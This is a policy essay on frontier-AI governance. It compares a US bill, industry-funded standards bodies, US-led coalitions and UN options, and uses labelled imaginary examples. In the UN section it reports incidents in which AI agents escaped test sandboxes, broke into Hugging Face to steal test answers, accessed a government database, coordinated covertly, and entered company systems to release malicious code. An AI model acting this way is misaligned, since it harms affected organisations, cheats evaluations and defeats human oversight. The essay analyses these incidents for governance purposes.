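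| Outside review | Licensed verifier for large developers, every six months | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier for very large ones, at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same; up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| Power to stop a model | Court orders to comply with the act | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
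| Money | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | No appropriation; registration fees |
| State laws displaced | Those aimed at developing AI models | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

Under the July bill, fewer companies need an outsider to judge whether their precautions are good enough. In June, every large developer would have needed a verifier, a private organisation with a government licence that checks whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. In July, only very large developers need one. The others hire an ordinary auditor, who checks only whether the company has followed its own framework. Northlight earns $2 billion a year, so after three years at that level it would pass the revenue test for very large developers. But if it had spent $9 billion on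 AI in that time instead of $10 billion, it would not need a verifier to judge its framework.

A wealthy laboratory that sells nothing would escape even the audit, because the bill covers only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, whereas Anthropic's framework covers those that meet either. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models become cheap to train, only Congress could bring their developers into the stricter tiers.

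Both texts define adequate precautions as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Under this test, a verifier who expects a model to greatly advance medical research could accept a risk that no aviation inspector would. The July bill also requires a developer to answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but later regulations would determine when the developer must follow them.

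The biggest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control. The first order could last up to 45 days, and 90-day orders could follow while the danger lasted. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could face ten years in prison.

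The secretary could act on a discovery by government scientists that Heron's filters fail, which an agency bound by Anthropic's list of violations could not do. But the president could fire the secretary at will, and except on constitutional claims, no court could review the first order unless a final order followed. A company could get a hearing sooner, but only from the Commerce Department. The bill would still constrain the president by making these orders the only way any official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out some of the improvisation of summer 2026, although a government that gave a different reason, such as export policy, could probably still act outside the bill.

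Neither text requires the government test before release that OpenAI itself proposed. The June draft would have authorised ten times CAISI's present budget. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, authorises no money, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, was seeking extra money for CAISI through the ordinary budget, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But the bill gives the new job to an Under Secretary and doesn't mention CAISI.

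The July version would displace state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but with no end date. States could still enforce their general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. The effect on California's existing law is less clear. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court would have to decide whether an obligation from 2025 is new. If it is, Khan's gap would open. The bill would displace state law on enactment, because it sets no later date, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the largest would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one.

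LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The record showed no further action by early September, and the bill faces the same January deadline as the others. It has bipartisan sponsors but not necessarily broad support. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

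### How FINRA works

The other way to build a modest body is to let the industry pay for it, as American brokers do. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would police their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. One such association, FINRA, took its present form in 2007.

FINRA writes rules, inspects its roughly 3,000 member firms and punishes violations. The firms pay it fees based on factors such as revenue, staff numbers and trading, and it also charges for registering brokers. Governors who represent the public outnumber those from the industry on its board.

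The SEC must approve most FINRA rules before they take effect, and it can change them, inspect FINRA's work and hear appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Those firms can then go to a federal court. FINRA can enforce its rules because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* in 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same objection unless a government agency made the final decision.

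### Hassabis's plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposes a Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on those that concern national security.

A model would count as frontier if it reached set scores on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. Benchmarks could identify a dangerous model that falls below a compute threshold, regardless of its origin or whether its weights were open. But nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, so under this rule a developer could not know in advance that a training run would need oversight.

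At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the US.

That last step turns a voluntary review into a licence, which would make Hassabis's plan stricter than OpenAI's blueprint and, outside an emergency, stricter than the FRONTIER Act. But Hassabis sets no date for it and doesn't say who would decide that the process works. Developers would fund the body in the meantime, and some would have little reason to hurry the change. Others might want the rule sooner, because a company that already submits its models gains when its rivals have to do the same.

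Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough, but competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Brokers' associations have some protection because the SEC supervises them closely, and an AI body would need similar supervision or an exemption from Congress.

It is unclear who would supervise a private body. The SEC has thousands of staff and some ninety years of securities law behind it, while CAISI is small and depends on voluntary agreements. Even with a private body, the government would have to build the expertise to tell when that body is wrong.

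### Who pays and who writes the tests

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption when a regulator relies on the industry for money, staff and information. The body Hassabis proposes would start out relying on AI developers for all three. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable. They wrote after Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing such a plan, and they raise five unresolved questions about it: independence, access and talent, measurement, national security, and legitimacy.

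The plan's independence has been compared with that of credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid these agencies to grade them. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could try another, and many securities with top grades later collapsed. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to banks, but the final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and it never adopted it. Random assignment of evaluators, which Anthropic suggests for high-stakes cases, could meet the same resistance.

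The comparison fits the FRONTIER Act's verifiers better than it fits Hassabis's body, because very large developers would choose their own verifier. Verifiers would still have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if models they passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on their independence. But the bill would shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to foresee, so losing their licence would be the main penalty they could face.

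Hassabis's body would have no competitors, so a developer couldn't choose another reviewer. Its weakness is that so few companies would fund it. FINRA has 3,000 members and doesn't depend on any one of them, but Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If they paid equal shares, each would supply about a fifth of the industry's contribution and could threaten to withhold its money or, while review was voluntary, its models. A public majority on the board wouldn't remove that pressure. Nguyen and colleagues add that even public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, which they call "composition drift".

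One proposal would split up the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay only for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. One suggested pairing is a research organisation such as RAND, for national security, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome result. This deals with the threat better than board seats do, but someone still has to provide the money from outside the industry.

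Control of the tests may matter even more than control of the budget. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the developers would supply much of the data. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Without lying, a company could argue for the tests that its own safeguards handle well, and officials might not know enough to object.

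Khan accepts that industry has to contribute, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Hassabis wants his proposed body to eventually write tests that developers can't see beforehand, which would also make it harder to train a model to pass them. Khan suggests cooling-off periods for staff who move between the industry and its evaluator, and rules that keep them out of decisions about former employers. Nguyen and colleagues would pay for students' training in return for public service, so that evaluation becomes a career of its own. They also want the body to certify a developer's continuing monitoring instead of a single test score, because the model may soon change.

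Khan also questions the need for private assessors. The federal government uses them to check cloud-computing services because there are too many services for officials to assess. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner, and without taking fees from the company under test. That is a good argument if the government can hire the testers. Otherwise, officials will still depend on people from the industry, whatever the body's legal form.

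Secrecy is a problem FINRA never had to solve. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Keeping too much secret could turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies, but avoiding classified work could cause it to miss serious threats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearances pass on intelligence about threats but not write the tests. The body would also decide, before the first dangerous finding, what goes into public ratings, what only the developer sees and what the government classifies.

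Legitimacy is the hardest to arrange from Washington. Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. The paper proposes reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protecting money for studying effects on people's rights. Hassabis hopes the work of his proposed body will grow into shared international standards, but if developers come to need a pass to enter the US market, foreign ones will have to meet an American test long before their governments have agreed to it.

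## The case for an international body led by the United States

Several company heads have proposed an alternative to a purely American test. A group of willing governments, led by the United States, would agree on standards and let other countries join later.

The argument for starting with a small group is mostly that it can act faster. The UN's Global Dialogue, open to every member state, is still only a yearly discussion. By contrast, the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. FATF started with sixteen members and published forty recommendations within a year. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories now say they follow the rules. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, sees the G7 becoming a hub for flexible coalitions of this kind.

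FATF's recommendations spread partly because it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. A club for AI would also need to give outsiders a reason to join. Access to frontier models might be enough, since members can withhold it from everyone else. Safer AI would not be, because countries that stay out benefit from it too.

The simplest reason for the US to lead is that most of the companies that make advanced AI models are American. OpenAI adds that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can replicate.

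### Altman's forum

Altman called for a US-led coalition in an Axios interview (2024) and proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". The UN's scientific panel can also publish analysis, but it has no benefits to withhold from governments that ignore it.

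Altman also wrote that the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. The forum could threaten a country with the loss of OpenAI's models, but that threat wouldn't restrain OpenAI, which already has them. To restrain a developer, members would have to refuse to buy from any company that broke the standards. A forum meant to govern both countries and developers would therefore need to control access to both models and markets.

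His examples were aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. Aviation is probably the closest to what he describes. Nearly every country has accepted common safety standards by treaty, but the FAA checks whether foreign regulators meet them, and the US can restrict flights by airlines from countries that fall short. When the FAA decided in 2021 that Mexico's regulator did not meet the standards, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but couldn't add new ones until 2023.

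The forum would not replace national law. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) reproduced, Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Lehane calls national legislation "critical" to a US-led framework. OpenAI's later proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, added common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents.

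### One country's choice

Maravia, an imaginary country of 25 million people, has large banks, good hospitals and no frontier developer. If it joins the forum, it gets Heron, the imaginary American model from the earlier sections. In return, it must enforce the forum's standards at home, act against people who misuse models, and refuse to host developers that ignore the rules.

If Maravia stayed out, it could still use AI, because Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download. The benefit of membership is the difference in value between Heron and the best model Maravia could get elsewhere. If that difference is worth $6 billion a year and following the rules costs $1 billion, joining looks like an easy choice.

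The trouble is that Maravia might lose Heron after building its hospitals' software around it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off worldwide. America's allies lost access too, without having broken any rule. Suppose a similar order would cost Maravia $12 billion in disruption, as well as that year's $6 billion benefit. If *p* is the chance of such an order in a given year, joining is worthwhile when

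6(1 − *p*) − 12*p* > 1

which means when *p* is below 5/18, or about 28 percent. If other developers catch up and Heron's advantage shrinks to $2 billion, the limit falls to 1/14, or about 7 percent. The figures are invented, but the relationship doesn't depend on them. The better the alternatives, the more reliable the US has to be before membership is worth having.

Maravia could also sign, take Heron and then enforce the rules halfheartedly. It will obey only if it expects the other members to notice violations and act on them. If they took Heron away, its developer would lose a customer and Washington would lose some goodwill, so a smaller penalty might be more believable. The forum could let Maravia keep Heron but delay its access to the next model, much as the FAA let Mexico's existing flights continue.

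This incentive works best on countries that don't build frontier models. Their cooperation is still useful against misuse, stolen weights and developers looking for a lenient host. But countries with their own frontier developers have much less to gain from access to another country's models, and the most dangerous models are likely to come from those countries.

### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's plan emphasizes chips more than models. In the essay that proposed an FAA for AI, he also called for a coalition of democracies that would freely share advanced chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. He credits US export controls with much of the American lead over China and wants to tighten them and coordinate them with allies.

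Chips have an advantage as leverage because they can't be downloaded. They also give allies more of a say, because the US can't run this policy alone. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the leading chips. In Altman's forum an ally like Maravia is mainly a customer, while some members of Amodei's coalition would control part of the chip supply chain that the others need.

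Besides setting safety standards, the coalition would coordinate its members' rules on AI risks so that companies faced compatible requirements, and could harmonise drug approval. Members would defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence, and help each other through unemployment crises. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which covered the version Amodei took to the G7, compared it to a "NATO for AI". Each state would still keep "full authority over its own affairs". The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards. Ideally, Amodei writes, the whole world would join.

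Amodei and Altman differ most clearly on China. Amodei would deny China advanced chips now and let it join only if it rejected AI-powered repression and adopted safeguards against it, which would require a large change in how China is governed. Altman's only published condition is that a country take part and follow the rules, and he cites the IAEA, which worked while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. His condition leaves room for China, but Lehane has described a forum for "the different democratic countries", so it is unclear whether OpenAI would invite China at the start.

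They also differ on enforcement. Altman would withhold models from countries and companies that don't follow the rules. Amodei would withhold chips from adversaries outside the coalition, even if they had good safety rules. Within the coalition, he relies on each government to enforce its own law, and he doesn't explain what would happen to a member that stopped meeting the standards. The obvious penalty is losing access to chips, but that would be hard to impose on the Netherlands or Taiwan.

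### The lunch in Évian

Both men had already presented their ideas to governments at a closed lunch on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea had joined the G7 leaders for the summit's work on AI. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. Besides Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the executives included Alexandr Wang of Meta, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the heads of Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Executives from Italian, Indian and Japanese AI companies also attended. Altman sat beside Trump and was the first chief executive to speak, an OpenAI official told Semafor (*AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).

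Much of what is public about the conversation comes from OpenAI's briefing and from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. In OpenAI's account, Altman asked for "an international forum for discussion" that would set testing standards, analyse risks and serve as a venue for cooperation. He went further in an article two weeks later, proposing that access depend on following the rules. On the day of the lunch, Lehane had already told reporters that standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

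Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei wanted structured access to frontier models, cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and trade that excluded China in chips and critical components. PYMNTS wrote that the technology leaders wanted China left out of the coalition, but the CNBC source attributed the idea only to Amodei, and only about trade.

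Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the US could lead. According to the OpenAI official, he compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created the board after the financial crisis to coordinate financial regulation. Its standards have no legal force until a country adopts them, which suits the idea of a club of sovereign states. China is a member, though, so Carney's model doesn't fit Amodei's coalition very well.

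Governments were also discussing the more immediate problem of how to regain the access they had lost five days earlier. A "trusted partners" scheme would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyberdefences, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme could provide a way around the US restrictions before anyone had agreed on a single safety standard.

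The leaders put very little in writing. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. It does not mention a forum. But at his closing press conference, the French president, Emmanuel Macron (2026), said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards, and that ministers would finalise the work in September. None of the nine statements he listed as unanimously adopted by the leaders was devoted to frontier AI. The Next Web reported no binding commitments. The leaders probably did want to cooperate, but the evidence that governments had agreed to a new body comes mostly from Macron and Lehane, who both had reason to present the lunch as a success.

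Progress after that was slow. In late September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (CP24, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October and issued a chair's statement on AI security, but Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that setting up a high-level expert group was still only an option. On 9 November the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which affirmed a "common responsibility" to build safe AI.

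### Who writes the rules

The companies want common standards partly because different rules in every country would divide their market. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Amodei urging governments at the lunch to "resist the temptation to splinter". The commentary recommends accepting the offer, but with governments and civil society helping to write the standards and with compulsory compliance. It would also extend the standards to how companies treat competitors and customers, including whether smaller developers can get computing power.

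The Brookings commentary cites FATF and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets capital rules that national regulators enforce. (Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, not G7 leaders after the 2008 crisis as the commentary says, though it did write stricter rules after the crisis.) Neither body has a police force, so they support the idea that a club can set standards and leave enforcement to its members.

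Altman could reply that his forum already has a penalty, since access depends on following the rules. That is a fair answer for a country like Maravia, but a much weaker one for developers, because OpenAI's own blueprint would not let CAISI stop a release. An international standard that the US enforced by withholding access would be compulsory mainly for the countries that buy the models.

Widening the standards to cover competition could delay agreement on testing for biological weapons, because Europe and the US have fought for years over how to regulate large technology companies. Giving civil society a seat seems easier and would bring in people who aren't paid by the companies, although they would need access to the models to contribute much on technical questions.

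### American control

The order against Anthropic made the allies' main worry much more concrete. Raphaël Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that no G7 member wants to depend on the US for AI, and sees a sign of this in the fact that every G7 country had an AI company at the lunch. PYMNTS reports European fears of an American "kill switch", and Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, describes growing calls in Europe for technological independence. The EU also has less need for American leadership on AI rules because it already has its own.

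Still, European leaders have not rejected cooperation. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, said at the lunch that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest, because "our financial systems are interconnected". Bitter expects G7 countries to pursue independence and cooperation at the same time. That would be sensible for Maravia too, because money spent on a fallback model would reduce the $12 billion cost of a cut-off and make joining less risky.

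Supporters of a US-led body can also argue that it would restrain the US government, which can already cut off foreign users without consulting anyone. Members could ask it to cut users off only on published grounds, with advance notice and a right of appeal. Those terms would leave members better off than they are now. A later president might not keep a predecessor's promise, so a cautious ally would want the terms in a US statute.

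Even a statute might not make the rules apply equally to the leading country. In 2016, assessors for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gave the US their lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies. FATF never blacklisted the US, and it did not raise the rating until 2024. A forum that relied on American AI models would find it even harder to penalise the US, because its members would be threatening to withhold something the US supplies.

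### A club without China

If Chinese developers keep advancing while the club's members hold back, the members will lose ground. Because they know this, they may never hold back. Excluding China also encourages it to offer an alternative, and Tanner and colleagues report that it wants to build its own institutions for AI governance. Two rival clubs would give countries like Maravia a choice of suppliers, so each club would have less power to insist on strict rules.

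Part of the race is between American companies, though, and a US-led body could slow that part without China's participation. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had to finish the same tests before release, none would lose customers to the other two by being careful. The tests could also make it harder for terrorists to misuse American models. These are good reasons for such a body, but they don't answer the objection about China, because the US government might relax the tests as soon as a Chinese model nearly matched American ones.

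Amodei answers that the coalition would leave democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments that never join. This addresses who would win the race more than how to slow it. A supporter could add that a lead would give members time for safety work. If export controls kept China a year behind, members could spend three months on extra testing and still be ahead. But they would have to be willing to give up part of their lead. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would eventually shorten the lead.

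Altman's looser membership rule would make it easier to bring China in, but China might not want to join a body led by the US. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raised that doubt in September, as American and Chinese officials began a week of talks on AI safety. FATF admitted China eighteen years after it began, but Amodei thinks AI could amount to a "country of geniuses" within a year or two.

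## The case for a worldwide authority under the United Nations

A body that included China from the start would avoid that wait. China and the United States are already members of the United Nations, along with 191 other countries. Most of those 191 have no frontier AI developer, and their leaders were not at the lunch in Évian.

A frontier model can harm countries other than the one where it is developed. In July 2026, OpenAI models that should have had no internet access broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither France nor Australia had any say in how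 OpenAI tested its agents. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that month that AI acting outside human control is a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Supporters of a UN authority argue that people exposed to a risk should have some control over it. The argument also has an economic version. The US has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if a disaster would hurt people everywhere equally, a US agency that counted only harm to Americans would count about 4 percent of the damage. But American companies and investors would collect far more than 4 percent of the profits from AI. Even an honest and competent American regulator could therefore approve a model that the world as a whole should refuse.

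Legitimacy also affects whether rules work. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Maravia, the imaginary country from the previous section, would probably be one of the 118. Its police and courts would have to act against people who misused a model, but they would have less reason to work hard at enforcing rules that other governments wrote.

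Countries also disagree about whose officials should judge a model. The US has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, according to the UN panel's first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. China is unlikely to let American officials decide which Chinese models are safe, and Congress is at least as unlikely to let Chinese officials judge American ones. Maravia might accept either country's regulator, but its supplier could then cut it off for reasons unrelated to safety. All three might more readily accept a finding from international staff.

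These arguments support worldwide membership for some jobs more than others. An agreement to slow down AI development mainly needs the US and China, and 191 more signatures would add little. Worldwide membership matters more for misuse, because a criminal can run a downloaded model in any country, and for incidents, because the victims may be anywhere. Countries could also have a voice without having equal votes. The IAEA's 35-seat board reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI authority could do something similar.

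### From the advisory body to Geneva

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of a UN body for AI in July 2023, when the Security Council held its first meeting on the technology. That autumn he appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies and universities. In September 2024 its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and a small AI office inside the UN.

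The report did not recommend an agency. It questioned the comparison with nuclear energy, which depends on scarce materials that governments largely control, whereas AI has countless uses and private companies develop much of it. But the report left the option open, saying that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor and verify compliance and enforce the rules. People who want an agency now can argue that the incidents of summer 2026 meet that condition, or at least come much closer to it than anything in 2024.

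Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month, and the General Assembly set the terms of both in August 2025. China's deputy foreign minister praised them as "important platforms" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The US voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, but no country has a veto in the Assembly, so the panel went ahead.

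The scientific panel can't demand access to a model or question a company's staff, so it depends on what others disclose. It can still work fairly quickly. In September 2026, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, it published a brief explaining how OpenAI's agents had left their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Such briefs are useful to a government like Maravia's, which has few experts of its own, but the panel had no power to make OpenAI change anything.

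The Global Dialogue has no such powers either, but it can bring a subject to every government's attention. Its first session, in Geneva, followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. The discussions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety and human rights. The US sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a Brookings discussion later that month thought the session had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract.

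In the consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN agency that followed the wishes of most of its members might therefore spend more effort on spreading AI than on restraining it. Supporters could reply that this demand for help is the obvious basis for a bargain, in which poorer countries get help and enforce the safety rules in return.

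### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call a meeting on frontier AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members were already divided at the Council's September 2025 debate over whether to govern AI centrally or country by country. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the 2026 meeting was the first to deal specifically with safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

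The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it and later gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). They included the Hugging Face break-in and a series of incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both developers had already promised to make their models more secure. Barrot concludes that a model able to act outside the limits its designers set is a real threat, serious enough for the Council to take up. Calling it a threat matters legally because the UN Charter lets the Council impose sanctions only after it finds a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

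At the meeting, Barrot urged governments to write common rules within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He regards the session as the first step in a regulatory effort that will take time but is irreversible. The session was only a briefing, so the Council did not adopt any rules.

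*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. The company heads asked for less. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways to verify commitments and common tests for dangerous models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to publish full records of what their agents do. He was more worried about only a few companies and countries having powerful AI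 than about the technology itself.

The United States flatly rejected a worldwide authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said concerns about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (quoted in Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He offered allies a share of the technology's benefits instead. President Trump had rejected international oversight at the UN the day before (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

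China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, a description that fits Amodei's coalition fairly well. He also called for an early global framework with broad support, which would coordinate countries' strategies, rules and standards. But Xinhua's account of his speech includes no offer to let outsiders test Chinese models, and China could probably accept everything he asked for without giving up any control over its own developers.

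Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and governments to negotiate by consensus, which would let any one of them block an agreement. Britain was closer to France's position. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported a single set of global standards but plans to pursue them through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The G20 includes the US, China and several large developing countries, and is much easier to manage than a meeting of all 193 UN members, but Maravia would still not take part.

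### China's organisation in Shanghai

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. Fu told the Security Council that the organisation was the first intergovernmental body for AI and that any country could join.

The organisation rests on a separate agreement among the countries that sign it. It is not part of the UN, and the General Assembly did not create it. Chinese officials present it as support for a UN-centred system, in which Shanghai would help countries build up their AI while the UN remained the main place to discuss rules. It could also be an alternative if the UN makes no progress, or if the US forms a group without China. Tanner and colleagues report that it had few high-level signatories, none of them Western and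 few African, and that some participants in their discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments.

The organisation would appeal to Maravia for its practical benefits, which might include training, open models that Maravia can run on its own computers, and perhaps a voice in a body that wants members. But the argument that no country should have to depend on a rival's regulator applies to a body based in Shanghai as much as to one based in Washington. To answer that objection, the organisation would have to let other members outvote China. It would also need testing powers before it could do much about dangerous models.

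### Guterres's one-year deadline

AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a candidate to succeed Guterres as Secretary-General called on 16 September 2026 for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. The comparison conveys how serious the danger might be, but the nuclear rules are an odd model for anyone who wants every country to have a voice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI version would preserve the American and Chinese lead. A new Secretary-General could not impose such rules anyway, because the job has no power to make law. The Security Council also nominates the Secretary-General, so the US could veto a candidate whose plans it disliked.

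Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, made his own proposal on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which the UN and the government of Barbados hosted. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop a framework within a year, with credible, independent oversight. He wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that he did not think one model would suit every country and asked instead for common terms and comparable evaluations. That sounds more like a network of national bodies with independent oversight than a single world regulator.

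The summit drew more than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. It issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which calls for governments, businesses, lenders and charitable foundations to spend more on AI capacity-building in poorer countries. According to Xinhua's accounts, the one-year deadline came from Guterres and was not in the summit's text. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips so that every country would have some computing power.

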